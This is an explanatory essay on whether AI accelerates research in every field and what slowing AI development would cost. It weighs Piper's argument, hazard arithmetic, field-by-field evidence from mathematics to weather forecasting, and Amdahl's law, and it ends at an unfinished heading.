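# Can AI speed up all of science at once, and what would slowing it cost?

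## What is the argument about AI, research and the cost of slowing down?

Researchers in almost every field can use AI in their own work, which is unusual for a technology. One argument against slowing AI development is that if AI speeds up discovery in fields such as medicine, energy and materials, a slowdown would delay those discoveries, and people would die in the meantime of diseases that faster research would have cured. This argument depends on AI being a general-purpose research accelerant, meaning a technology that speeds up discovery in many fields. Many who make the argument add that other dangerous technologies, such as engineered viruses, would be free to advance during a slowdown.

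Slowing AI became an active policy question in 2026, when 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. By the end of September, a bill to ban the most capable systems was before Congress, and six companies had signed a White House accord. Basu summed up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) as press ahead and "police yourselves".

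The journalist Kelsey Piper argued for slowing down in her 2023 essay "The costs of caution", but she also presented the case against it fairly. Several groups had just called for a moratorium on AI development, and a Twitter user named Josh Cason had replied that people with a terminal illness or a dying relative could not wait. Piper thought he deserved a proper answer. She wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, and that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. Five million families a year, she added, bury a child under five. Tens of thousands of people work on problems like these, but she noted that in every field dozens of useful questions go unstudied because nobody is free to study them.

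AI could supply the missing researchers, because the computers that train a model can then run many copies of it. Piper cited a colleague's estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, would be enough to run it on tens of millions of tasks in parallel. She expected the number to be even higher for AI that outdid human experts. The world had tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and it might then have hundreds of millions of better ones. Even at the cautious end of those ranges, 100 million against 100,000, the effort would be a thousand times greater. Piper concluded that anyone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of AI that can do a human researcher's work.

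The weak step in the argument is from effort to results. If progress rose in proportion to effort, a thousandfold increase would fit the progress of the 177 years between 2023 and 2200 into about nine weeks, and nobody believes that. Piper already allows for a large loss between effort and results by saying "within years". Early critics of the essay pointed to the covid vaccines, which took very little time to design and far longer to test, make and distribute. Defenders answered that a cure in 2040 instead of 2200 is still an enormous gain, even if trials take up several of the years before 2040. Both points can be right, and how much of the speedup remains after testing and manufacturing is an empirical question.

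Piper still wanted AI to go slower. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance at more than a few extra years, but she thought the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe was too high. She added in a footnote that this judgment assumed little progress on building such systems safely, and that she hoped a slower pace would give people time to make that progress. She also observed that the hopes and the fears both depend on the belief that people may be able to build minds that can do everything humans do and much more.

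### The argument in five premises

Piper granted Cason most of what he said and rejected his conclusion. It is easier to see how she could do that with the steps set apart:

1. AI speeds up research in all fields.
2. The result is large benefits, cures for disease above all.
3. Slowing AI forgoes those benefits.
4. Slowing AI does not stop other dangerous technologies.
5. The danger from AI itself is not large enough to outweigh this.

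The first three premises establish a cost of delay, meaning the benefits lost because AI, or what it makes possible, arrives later. The fourth adds a second cost. The conclusion that AI should not be slowed also requires the fifth premise, on which Piper disagreed with Cason.

The premises call for quite different kinds of evidence. The first is a matter of measurement, using experiments that time researchers with and without AI, counts of results in each field, and economists' models of what happens when only part of a job gets faster. The word "all" matters because AI may help some fields much more than others. A mathematician can have a computer check a proof, so AI may transform mathematics and still do little for a field in which one experiment takes three years. Such an experiment is a bottleneck, a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the pace of the whole field.

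The useful evidence for the second premise is death statistics and medical history, mainly how long treatments have taken to get from the laboratory to patients. There are also forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). There is reason to be cautious about his forecast, since he sells the technology, but he makes it in an essay that argues for slowing AI down, so his commercial interest can't fully explain it.

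Whether slowing AI would mean losing its benefits depends on which kind of AI produces them. Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time, which can write code, read papers and plan experiments. Narrow AI means systems built for one kind of task, such as predicting the structures of proteins. Patients would lose little from a limit on frontier models if cures come mostly from narrow systems, but they would lose a great deal if general models end up running the research. The record of who discovered what, and with which tools, is directly relevant.

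"Forgoes" is also too strong a word for most proposals, which would postpone the benefits. Shortly before Piper wrote, Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, noted in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that a short delay is fine for posterity but could mean people now alive dying just before the benefits arrive (Grace, 2022). Grace listed the wish to avoid this among the less altruistic motives for rushing. That seems a little harsh, since a person can also want to hurry for the sake of others who are ill today, as Cason evidently did.

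The fourth premise has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that work on dangerous pathogens and weapons continues while AI is delayed. The strong version, which Grace reports hearing from others, is that advanced AI would reduce other existential risks (risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's prospects) by enough to make the world safer overall. The evidence here consists of risk estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, plus a judgment about whether AI would help defenders more than attackers. The premise is in tension with the first one, because an AI that speeds up research in *all* fields also speeds up the research behind those pathogens and weapons. A defender of the argument therefore needs some reason to think that protective work gains more.

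The fifth premise has the least evidence, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale. People reason from smaller incidents, laboratory tests of how models behave, and expert opinion. A rough calculation at least shows how large the danger would have to be to justify slowing down.

The argument uses the idea of a hazard, which is the chance of a death, or of a catastrophe, per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. Piper's 150,000 deaths a day come to about 55 million a year. Among roughly 8.2 billion people, that is an average hazard of death of about 0.67% a year. The most generous possible assumption about AI's benefits is that it would end all death on the day it arrived. A year's delay would then give the average living person a 0.67% chance of dying before that day. So if the extra year lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.67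 percentage points, the delay saves more of the people now alive than it loses. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, the threshold drops to about a third of a percentage point.

This calculation is crude. It treats the death of a ninety-year-old and of a child as the same loss, and it leaves out everyone not yet born, whose inclusion would push the threshold far lower. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this kind of calculation much further in a 2026 paper.) But it does show that the case for a delay depends on how much of the danger the delay removes, rather than on the total size of the danger. The usual wording of the fifth premise hides this. If a year's wait left the risk unchanged, even a very large risk would be no reason to wait that year. Amodei criticizes the proposals of 2023 on these grounds. He argues that the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much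 from them about controlling stronger ones, so the extra time would have helped little. He thinks that is no longer true. Piper, writing in 2023, had hoped that time would help even then.

### Inventing a method of inventing

The first premise builds on an idea from the economics of corn, that a tool for making discoveries can matter more than any single discovery. To make a hybrid, breeders first pollinate corn plants with their own pollen for four years or more, which produces weak inbred lines. Crossing two unrelated lines restores vigor, and some of the offspring are clearly better than the original varieties. The seed was too expensive to sell until 1918, when Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station suggested crossing two of these hybrids.

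Griliches (1957) called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing" in *Hybrid Corn*, his study of how the new seed spread. No single hybrid suited every farm, so breeders had to apply the method again for each area. Iowa's farmers planted 6% of their corn acreage with hybrid seed in 1935 and 90% in 1940. Farmers in the southern states got suitable hybrids substantially later and were slower to adopt them once they were available.

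To compare places, Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to the data for each one:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the percentage of acreage under hybrids at time t, K is the ceiling at which the spread stops, b is the speed of the spread, and a sets when it starts. The start, speed and ceiling all differed from place to place, and profit could explain much of the difference. Seed producers went first to areas where the market was dense and the costs of breeding and selling were low. Farmers switched faster, and more completely, where hybrids paid better. This history matters for claims that AI is speeding up science across the board, because hybridization, the original method of inventing, was very powerful and still reached different places years apart, for reasons that had as much to do with money as with biology.

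Eight years later the statistician I. J. Good took the idea to its limit. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People often quote the line without the condition, but Vernor Vinge included both in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

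Good (1965) also wrote, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His paper therefore contains both the urgency of the argument against slowing AI and the worry of its critics, and he did not treat these as opposing positions.

The modern version of the argument comes from economists. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) suggested in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* that AI may do more by becoming a general-purpose "method of invention" than by making the existing economy more efficient. They combined Griliches's idea of a method of invention with that of a general purpose technology, two ideas that had mostly been treated separately. A general purpose technology, such as the electric motor, is used across many sectors, leads to further innovation in them, and itself keeps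 improving fast.

A research tool can have one of these properties without the other. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for research, changed how biomedical scientists work but has no obvious use in aerospace or energy. Optical lenses had a wider reach. They were used in spectacles, and in microscopes and telescopes they opened new subjects to study. Digital computing is the closest precedent Cockburn and colleagues offer for a technology with both properties. They add that economists poorly understand the dynamics of such technologies.

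Cockburn and colleagues counted papers and patents in AI from 1990 to 2015 and found that work on learning algorithms shifted rapidly towards applications after 2009. These counts show that researchers were adopting the method, but not that they discovered anything sooner. One example in the published chapter was Atomwise, a company that used neural networks to pick out promising drug molecules, but they noted that no drug found by such methods had yet reached the market. They also expected access to large, detailed data sets to determine how well the method worked in each application, which again suggests uneven gains.

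Whether AI is an ordinary innovation or a general-purpose research accelerant affects how long its gains last. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) explains that most innovations raise productivity growth only until everyone has adopted them, while general-purpose technologies and new methods of invention keep raising it for a long time. A delay would therefore postpone a one-time gain if AI is an ordinary innovation, but if AI is a general-purpose research accelerant, a delay would postpone the start of a faster rate of discovery and every later discovery that depends on it.

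### What counts as slowing AI

The word "superintelligence" causes a good deal of confusion. Its usual technical meaning is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, which is close to what Good had in mind. American politicians now also use it for AI of every kind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with a new official name, "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord signed that day also uses the word in this broad sense, as Hiscott and Hendrycks point out in *AISN #83* (2026).

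*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's bill in Congress, uses a third meaning of superintelligence. It includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording could well cover models already on sale. The bill might therefore take away the best tools scientists have today, whereas a ban on superintelligence in the technical sense would take away none of them.

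"Slowing" is an equally loose term. For Grace, it includes reducing the speed of AI progress in general, moving people and money from riskier work to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. The policy debate of 2026 is mostly about three forms of slowing, each with different costs.

A one-year pause in frontier development would delay the benefits that depend on frontier models by about a year, perhaps less if companies use the time to prepare and then catch up.

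Pacing limits the speed of development without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for pacing but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Pacing can still cause as long a delay as a pause. At half speed, two years of progress takes four, so the benefits at the end arrive two years late, and the delay keeps growing for as long as the limit holds.

A ban forbids development outright and has no end date unless the law includes one. The Sanders–Casar bill combines two of the three forms. It would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator has rules in place.

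Societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. Grace lists many examples to show that restraint is possible, including nuclear energy, human cloning and early work on recombinant DNA, which researchers themselves suspended until they had agreed on guidelines. Another example on the list shows that restraint can also do harm. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed, by Grace's figure, 500,000 people a year worldwide.

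## How much has AI sped up research so far, and in which fields?

The argument's first premise is that AI speeds up research in all fields. As of late 2026, the evidence of a speedup is overwhelming in mathematics, good in weather forecasting and protein structure, and thin in almost every other field.

People who disagree about how much AI has sped up research are often counting different things. Some count the time saved on a task, such as checking a proof. Others count papers, discoveries, or technologies that people use. A large gain on one of these measures can come with no gain on another. In autumn 2026, for example, AI settled how fast matrix multiplication can be in principle, which is a major discovery but will not change practical computing. Similarly, a scientist can publish three times as many papers without discovering three times as much.

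### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If this is true, mathematicians can put the tightest possible limit on the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number.

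*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the letter in which Alpöge explains who did what. The work started from an older method by Stepanov, which had settled a similar problem for curves over finite fields. Stepanov used polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, and multiplicity has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and chose where to carry them over. Claude found the substitute for multiplicity, a long chain of "theta lifts" (a way of carrying functions from one group of symmetries to another). Alpöge counts tens of steps as striking as this one, and writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he also admits he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

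Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, or 41 days. This is a slightly misleading measure of the work, because the first entry is a result from OpenAI, a rival company, and Claude had already worked on the problem. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis and got a partial result about the zeta function instead, which Alpöge and a colleague then examined. In October, an AI proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Human experts did manage to unpack that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

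Checking the proof took even less time than finding it. Alpöge released it without a paper, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland logged the tests as they finished, and one independent checker verified the entire proof in 28 minutes. A day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and proof were correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Readers can therefore accept the result without trusting Alpöge or his employer, Anthropic, which sells Claude and had listed on the stock market the day before his announcement.

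We can only estimate how much sooner the proof arrived because of AI, since nobody can rerun the year without it. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s. If the 2035 forecast is taken literally, the November proof came about nine years early. Mowshowitz warns that many forecasters rarely update their numbers, so the real gap was probably somewhat smaller. One human mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a separate 940-page attempt, which he says is far from ready.

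One could suspect that earlier AI systems had solved just those famous problems that happened to be easy for them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that this suspicion doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because for decades people had named it in advance as the test.

The other big result of the autumn was in matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers the obvious way takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen got this down to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 further work had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI-generated work brought the exponent below 2.258 in late September and to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. Human researchers then found their own proofs and extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind. On 24 November OpenAI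 released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

That last part surprised many researchers, who had expected the answer to be 2. The proof works by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate theorem limits how far such networks can be compressed, and enough rounds would exceed that limit. The exponent of 9/4 now has a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI's record without Lean is worse. A sign error led the company to retract three papers on algebraic geometry in October, none of which it had formalized.

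### Checking old proofs

Some of the clearest time comparisons come from formalizing proofs, which produces little new mathematics. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check it, with every step that a human author would skip spelled out. Fermat's Last Theorem is a good test case. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles needed a year to repair it.

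In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formal version of the proof. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems. Only one researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed them during the run, sending occasional short instructions about which part to do next. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. A shared map of which theorems depended on which others solved this, on a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had designed. So people did a good deal of the work before the run began.

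Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London already had £1 million and five years to formalize the same theorem. Five years is about 166 times as long as Claude took, but this ratio overstates the speedup because the two projects had different goals. Claude followed an early, simplified version of the proof, while Buzzard is formalizing the modern one and has promised to add its foundations to the shared library and write a guide for human readers. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard was impressed by the formalization but not by the mathematics, which he said "adds nothing". The same article estimates that Claude's formalization cost $300,000, based on the list price of a comparable model.

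AI formalized proofs faster and faster over the year. Fifteen people had once taken six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups, which catalogs the basic building blocks of symmetry. The news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes an AI system that formalized this theorem and three others in about seven months, ending in August. A member of that team said the full classification was still a very long way off. Less than eight weeks after the report appeared, the company Axiom Math had finished formalizing it. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days through a proof of some 15,000 pages. They found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and had to resolve each one. In November, Axiom also formalized a 7,500-page reference work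 on algebraic geometry (*The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*).

Even here, human review has become a bottleneck. Mathlib, the shared library, does not accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor. About 3,000 proposed additions are open. Human understanding lags too. The prose draft of the Riemann proof was more than 250,000 pages long, and when it came out nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument. He expects other mathematicians to simplify it greatly. Until they do, mathematicians know the answer for certain but have only some of the ideas that usually come with it.

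### Fields that need experiments

Outside mathematics, ideas eventually have to be checked against the world. Machines have done this on a small scale for years. A robot called Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to tell them apart, ran the experiments and revised its hypotheses based on the results. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), who led the project, calls Adam the first machine to discover new knowledge in this way. He thinks AI is ahead of schedule for Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, but he also writes that most current systems automate a single task and that joining them up is the central problem.

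Structural biology has the best-known success. AlphaFold 2, a narrow AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and its database now holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists had worked out roughly 200,000 structures by experiment in the previous half century. This thousandfold difference overstates the speedup, because a prediction is not a measurement and many of the 200 million are of little interest. The effect on experimental work is a more useful measure. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, estimated that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new *experimental* structures, a large gain for one tool.

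In biomedicine, the most discussed case is Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose and criticize hypotheses. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a test with a team at Imperial College London that had spent about a decade finding out how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread between species of bacteria. The team had not yet published the answer, and Co-Scientist ranked the same answer first after two days. However, an earlier paper by the team had already revealed an important part of the solution. The two days also covered only producing the hypothesis, which we know is right because people had done the experiments.

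Gottweis and colleagues also had laboratories test proposals that were not already known to be right. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs to try against acute myeloid leukemia, and several inhibited leukemia cells in the laboratory at realistic doses. This is evidence that AI can propose useful experiments, though many drugs that work on cells fail in patients.

In materials science, claims of novelty need careful checking. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni et al., 2025) introduced MatterGen, a Microsoft system that designs crystals with requested properties. The team asked it for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals, made one of the proposed compounds and measured 169. An error of about 15% is respectable for a design made from scratch. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound was not new. He said that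 other chemists had described it in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

The most quoted number for this field, a 44% increase in materials discovered, still appears in arguments about AI and science but should be given no weight. It comes from a paper released in late 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, about an AI tool that a large American company had supposedly given to randomly chosen groups of its scientists. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, and AI automated 57% of the work of coming up with ideas. This would have been the best evidence that AI speeds up discovery in an experimental field. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. MIT gave few details, citing student privacy,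 but Piper (2026), in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, calls the paper a fraud.

In physics, AI has improved a tool for future discoveries and helped produce a theoretical result. Buchli and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, used AI to steady the mirrors of LIGO, an American observatory that detects ripples in space from colliding black holes. On the real instrument, the AI controller cut one troublesome source of noise by a factor of 30 or more, which should lead to more detections. AI's role in theoretical physics looks more like its role in mathematics. Guevara and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, worked out by hand a few cases of a formula for how certain particles scatter. An OpenAI model then guessed the general formula, and another proved it in about 12 hours.

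AI has gone furthest into daily use in weather forecasting. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its conventional one, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The centre reported that the AI model was up to 20% more accurate on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Forecasters can check their predictions within days, and they have decades of past weather data for training models. Climate scientists have much less evidence to work with, since a projection for 2080 can't be checked until then, and success in forecasting next week's weather doesn't necessarily carry over to climate.

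The social sciences have a rarer kind of evidence, a randomized trial. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science*, Brodeur and colleagues (2025) assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published results without AI, with AI as an assistant, or with AI in the lead. Teams with an AI assistant reproduced results about as often as teams without AI. Both did far better than the AI-led teams, and the teams without AI found the most major errors. The trial used 2024 chatbots, which were far weaker than current models, so it is poor evidence about what a social scientist could do with AI now. It does show that one shouldn't assume AI helps without measuring it.

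### Busier scientists and narrower science

Studies of science as a whole mostly count papers, because papers are easy to count. In the largest, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

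These figures compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not. Ambitious, well-funded scientists probably take up new tools sooner, and they would have published more anyway, so the true effect of AI on output is likely well below threefold. Most of the period also predates chatbots, so the AI used was mainly older machine learning.

Hao and colleagues also found that AI use was associated with a 4.6% fall in the range of topics scientists studied and 22% less engagement between scientists. Plausibly, AI draws people towards the same questions because it works best where there is already plenty of data. The 4.6% fall is small next to a tripling of output and doesn't show that AI is bad for science, but it bears on the word "all" in the first premise. Piper hoped in 2023 that AI would take up the questions nobody was free to study, and the fall is some evidence that it has so far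 done the reverse.

Chatbots have also raised output by making papers easier to write. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied about two million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. After researchers began using language models, they posted about a third more papers in physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50% more in biology and in social science. Polished writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI it was associated with a lower chance of publication in a journal. Some of the extra papers therefore probably add little to research.

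A controlled trial on software, which many sciences now depend on, shows why surveys of researchers' own impressions deserve little weight. Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 programmers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown is now out of date. The same group wrote in February 2026 that newer tools were probably speeding programmers up, but that it could no longer measure this well, partly because many programmers did not want to work without AI.

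The latest systems try to run entire research projects. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AGON*, deployed one such system in more than ten fields over three months, starting from brief descriptions of a topic. It went through thousands of rounds of planning, coding and auditing, and no human wrote any code. This is good evidence for one part of the first premise, that a single AI system can do research *tasks* in many fields without redesign. It is weak evidence of faster discovery, because the number of rounds measures the work put in rather than what was discovered. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave it to people to decide which results matter. They also report that the system can read a hundred papers in a crowded field and propose a natural next idea that is already in the hundred-and-first.

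### Piper's question in 2026

Piper, who had made the original case about as well as anyone, was asking by March 2026 where the results were. She notes that AI companies talk about science and medicine when they have to justify their technology to a skeptical public. If the point of AI is to cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease, she writes, it is fair to check whether any of this is happening. She finds obvious progress in coding and data analysis. She also describes AI as "scalable coding expertise and also scalable spam", which fits the evidence on preprints fairly well.

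Her 2023 prediction could still be right despite the lack of a cure, because it was about AI that can do a human researcher's work and allowed years after that point for a cure. Her essay came out eight months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An assessment of mathematics from March 2026 would now be badly out of date, while one of medicine would need much less revision. AI has produced promising hypotheses and results in cells, and some of its drug candidates are in clinical trials, but no large effect on how long people live has appeared yet.

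The table below compares the fields. The feedback times are rough judgments of how long it takes to find out whether a new idea is right, and they seem to partly explain the pattern.

| Field | Speedup so far | Feedback time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Riemann proof perhaps nine years ahead of forecasts | Hours to days, with a Lean proof | Very strong for the results, weak for the number of years |
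| Checking of long proofs | 11 days for Fermat, against a five-year human project | Hours to days | Strong, though the two projects had different goals |
| Theoretical computer science | Exponent down from 2.371 to 2.25 within weeks, after decades of slow progress | Days, with a Lean proof | Strong |
| Structural biology | Over 40% more experimental structures from AlphaFold users | Months to years for an experimental structure | Strong for the predictions, moderate for the 40% |
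| Biomedicine | Two days for a hypothesis; no measured gain in treatments | Weeks in cells, years in patients | A few well-described cases |
| Materials | No reliable figure | Weeks to months per compound | Weak, and MIT disowned the main study |
| Physics | At least 30 times less of one kind of noise at LIGO; 12 hours for one proof | Hours for a control system, years for new observations | A few well-described cases |
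| Weather | Up to 20% more accurate, for about a thousandth of the energy | Days | Strong, and in daily use |
| Climate | No reliable figure | Decades | Weak |
| Social science | No gain from AI assistance in reproducing studies | Hours to rerun an analysis, months to collect new data | One randomized trial, with the chatbots of 2024 |

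## Could AI speed up every field at once?

So far AI has done much more for mathematics than for medicine. The gap might close as the systems improve, or it might persist because of differences between the fields themselves. There are good reasons to expect that AI will eventually help every field, but also that some fields will gain ten or a hundred times as much as others.

### Why one technology might reach every field

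A human scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and usually knows one specialty. A company can copy a trained AI model as often as its computers allow, and set one copy to work on batteries and another on bacteria. The copies are also getting cheaper to run. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So even if AI stopped getting smarter, small laboratories in unfashionable fields could eventually afford work that only the richest companies can pay for now. This is an extrapolation, and Genewein and colleagues note that newer models may need much more computing power for each task.

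Methods and facts also carry over between fields. King describes how, in 1986, Don Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers. Separate literatures had linked each to the thickness of blood, but no publication had linked the oil to the disease. King thinks many such hypotheses remain unnoticed in published papers because nobody can read them all. An AI can read far more of them than a person can, and it doesn't have to choose a specialty first.

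The third reason is feedback from AI research. In a footnote to *The costs of caution*, Piper added that while some AIs did medical research, others would improve those digital researchers and others would build better hardware for them. Every field uses much the same models, so better models help every field almost immediately. In principle, this feedback could produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Genewein and colleagues point out that in natural systems, friction usually slows such growth into an S-shaped curve long before it gets extreme. They don't know when that would happen to AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

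### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, gives the best-known estimate of where this could lead. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can order materials and direct experiments. It runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

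The timeline starts only when such AI exists. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that this was still a year or two away if current trends continued.

His case for a tenfold speedup rests on how biology advances. He thinks more than half of all progress in the field comes from a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as new kinds of microscope and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR as a feature of bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

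This is decent evidence that a shortage of good ideas has sometimes held biology back. It is weaker evidence for a factor of ten, since we know only in hindsight that CRISPR was the bacterial oddity worth studying. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would still have needed experiments to tell it apart from many others that led nowhere.

Amodei doesn't claim that intelligence is enough. He borrows a way of thinking from economics, where the marginal return to an input is what you gain from a bit more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and he lists five things that could limit them:

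- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take the time they take, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data can be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can.
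- People impose constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials, and are slow to change their habits.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of thought can move.

Because of these limits, he is very skeptical that anyone could fit a century of biology into one year, but he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. These views are compatible if the obstacle is a fixed delay. Experiments need a certain number of rounds, and each round takes time, but thousands of projects can go through those rounds in parallel.

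### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose AI speeds up a share s of the time that a research project takes, makes that part k times as fast, and leaves the rest alone. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − s) + s/k, so:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose an AI works a hundred times as fast as people, so k = 100. In a field where it can take on 95% of the work, projects take 0.05 + 0.0095 = 0.0595 of the old time, a speedup of about 17. In a field where it can take on 40%, they take 0.60 + 0.004 = 0.604 of the old time, a speedup of about 1.7. The same AI speeds up the first field ten times as much as the second. These shares are only illustrations, but it is easy to think of fields at either end, such as one done entirely at a desk and one where most of the time goes on waiting for experiments.

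Making the AI faster barely helps the slower field. An infinitely fast AI would give speedups of 20 in the faster field and 1.67 in the slower one. For the slower field, that is less than 1% better than with the hundredfold AI. Extending the hundredfold AI from 40% of the slower field's work to 60% would help far more, raising the speedup to about 2.5. In the feedback argument, AI improves AI and k rises in every field at once, but the work that AI can't do stays as slow as before unless the better AI can take over some of it.

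The formula can also be used to check Amodei's estimate. An AI with k = 100 can make a project ten times as fast only if it takes over the work that fills about 91% of the project's time. That would be hard in biology, where growing cells can take weeks and animal experiments months. However, the formula only covers how long a single project takes. A field can also make ten times as many discoveries a year by running ten times as many projects at the usual speed, if it has the laboratories and staff. Amodei's tenfold speedup therefore depends on laboratory capacity about as much as on intelligence.

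### Inputs that cannot replace each other

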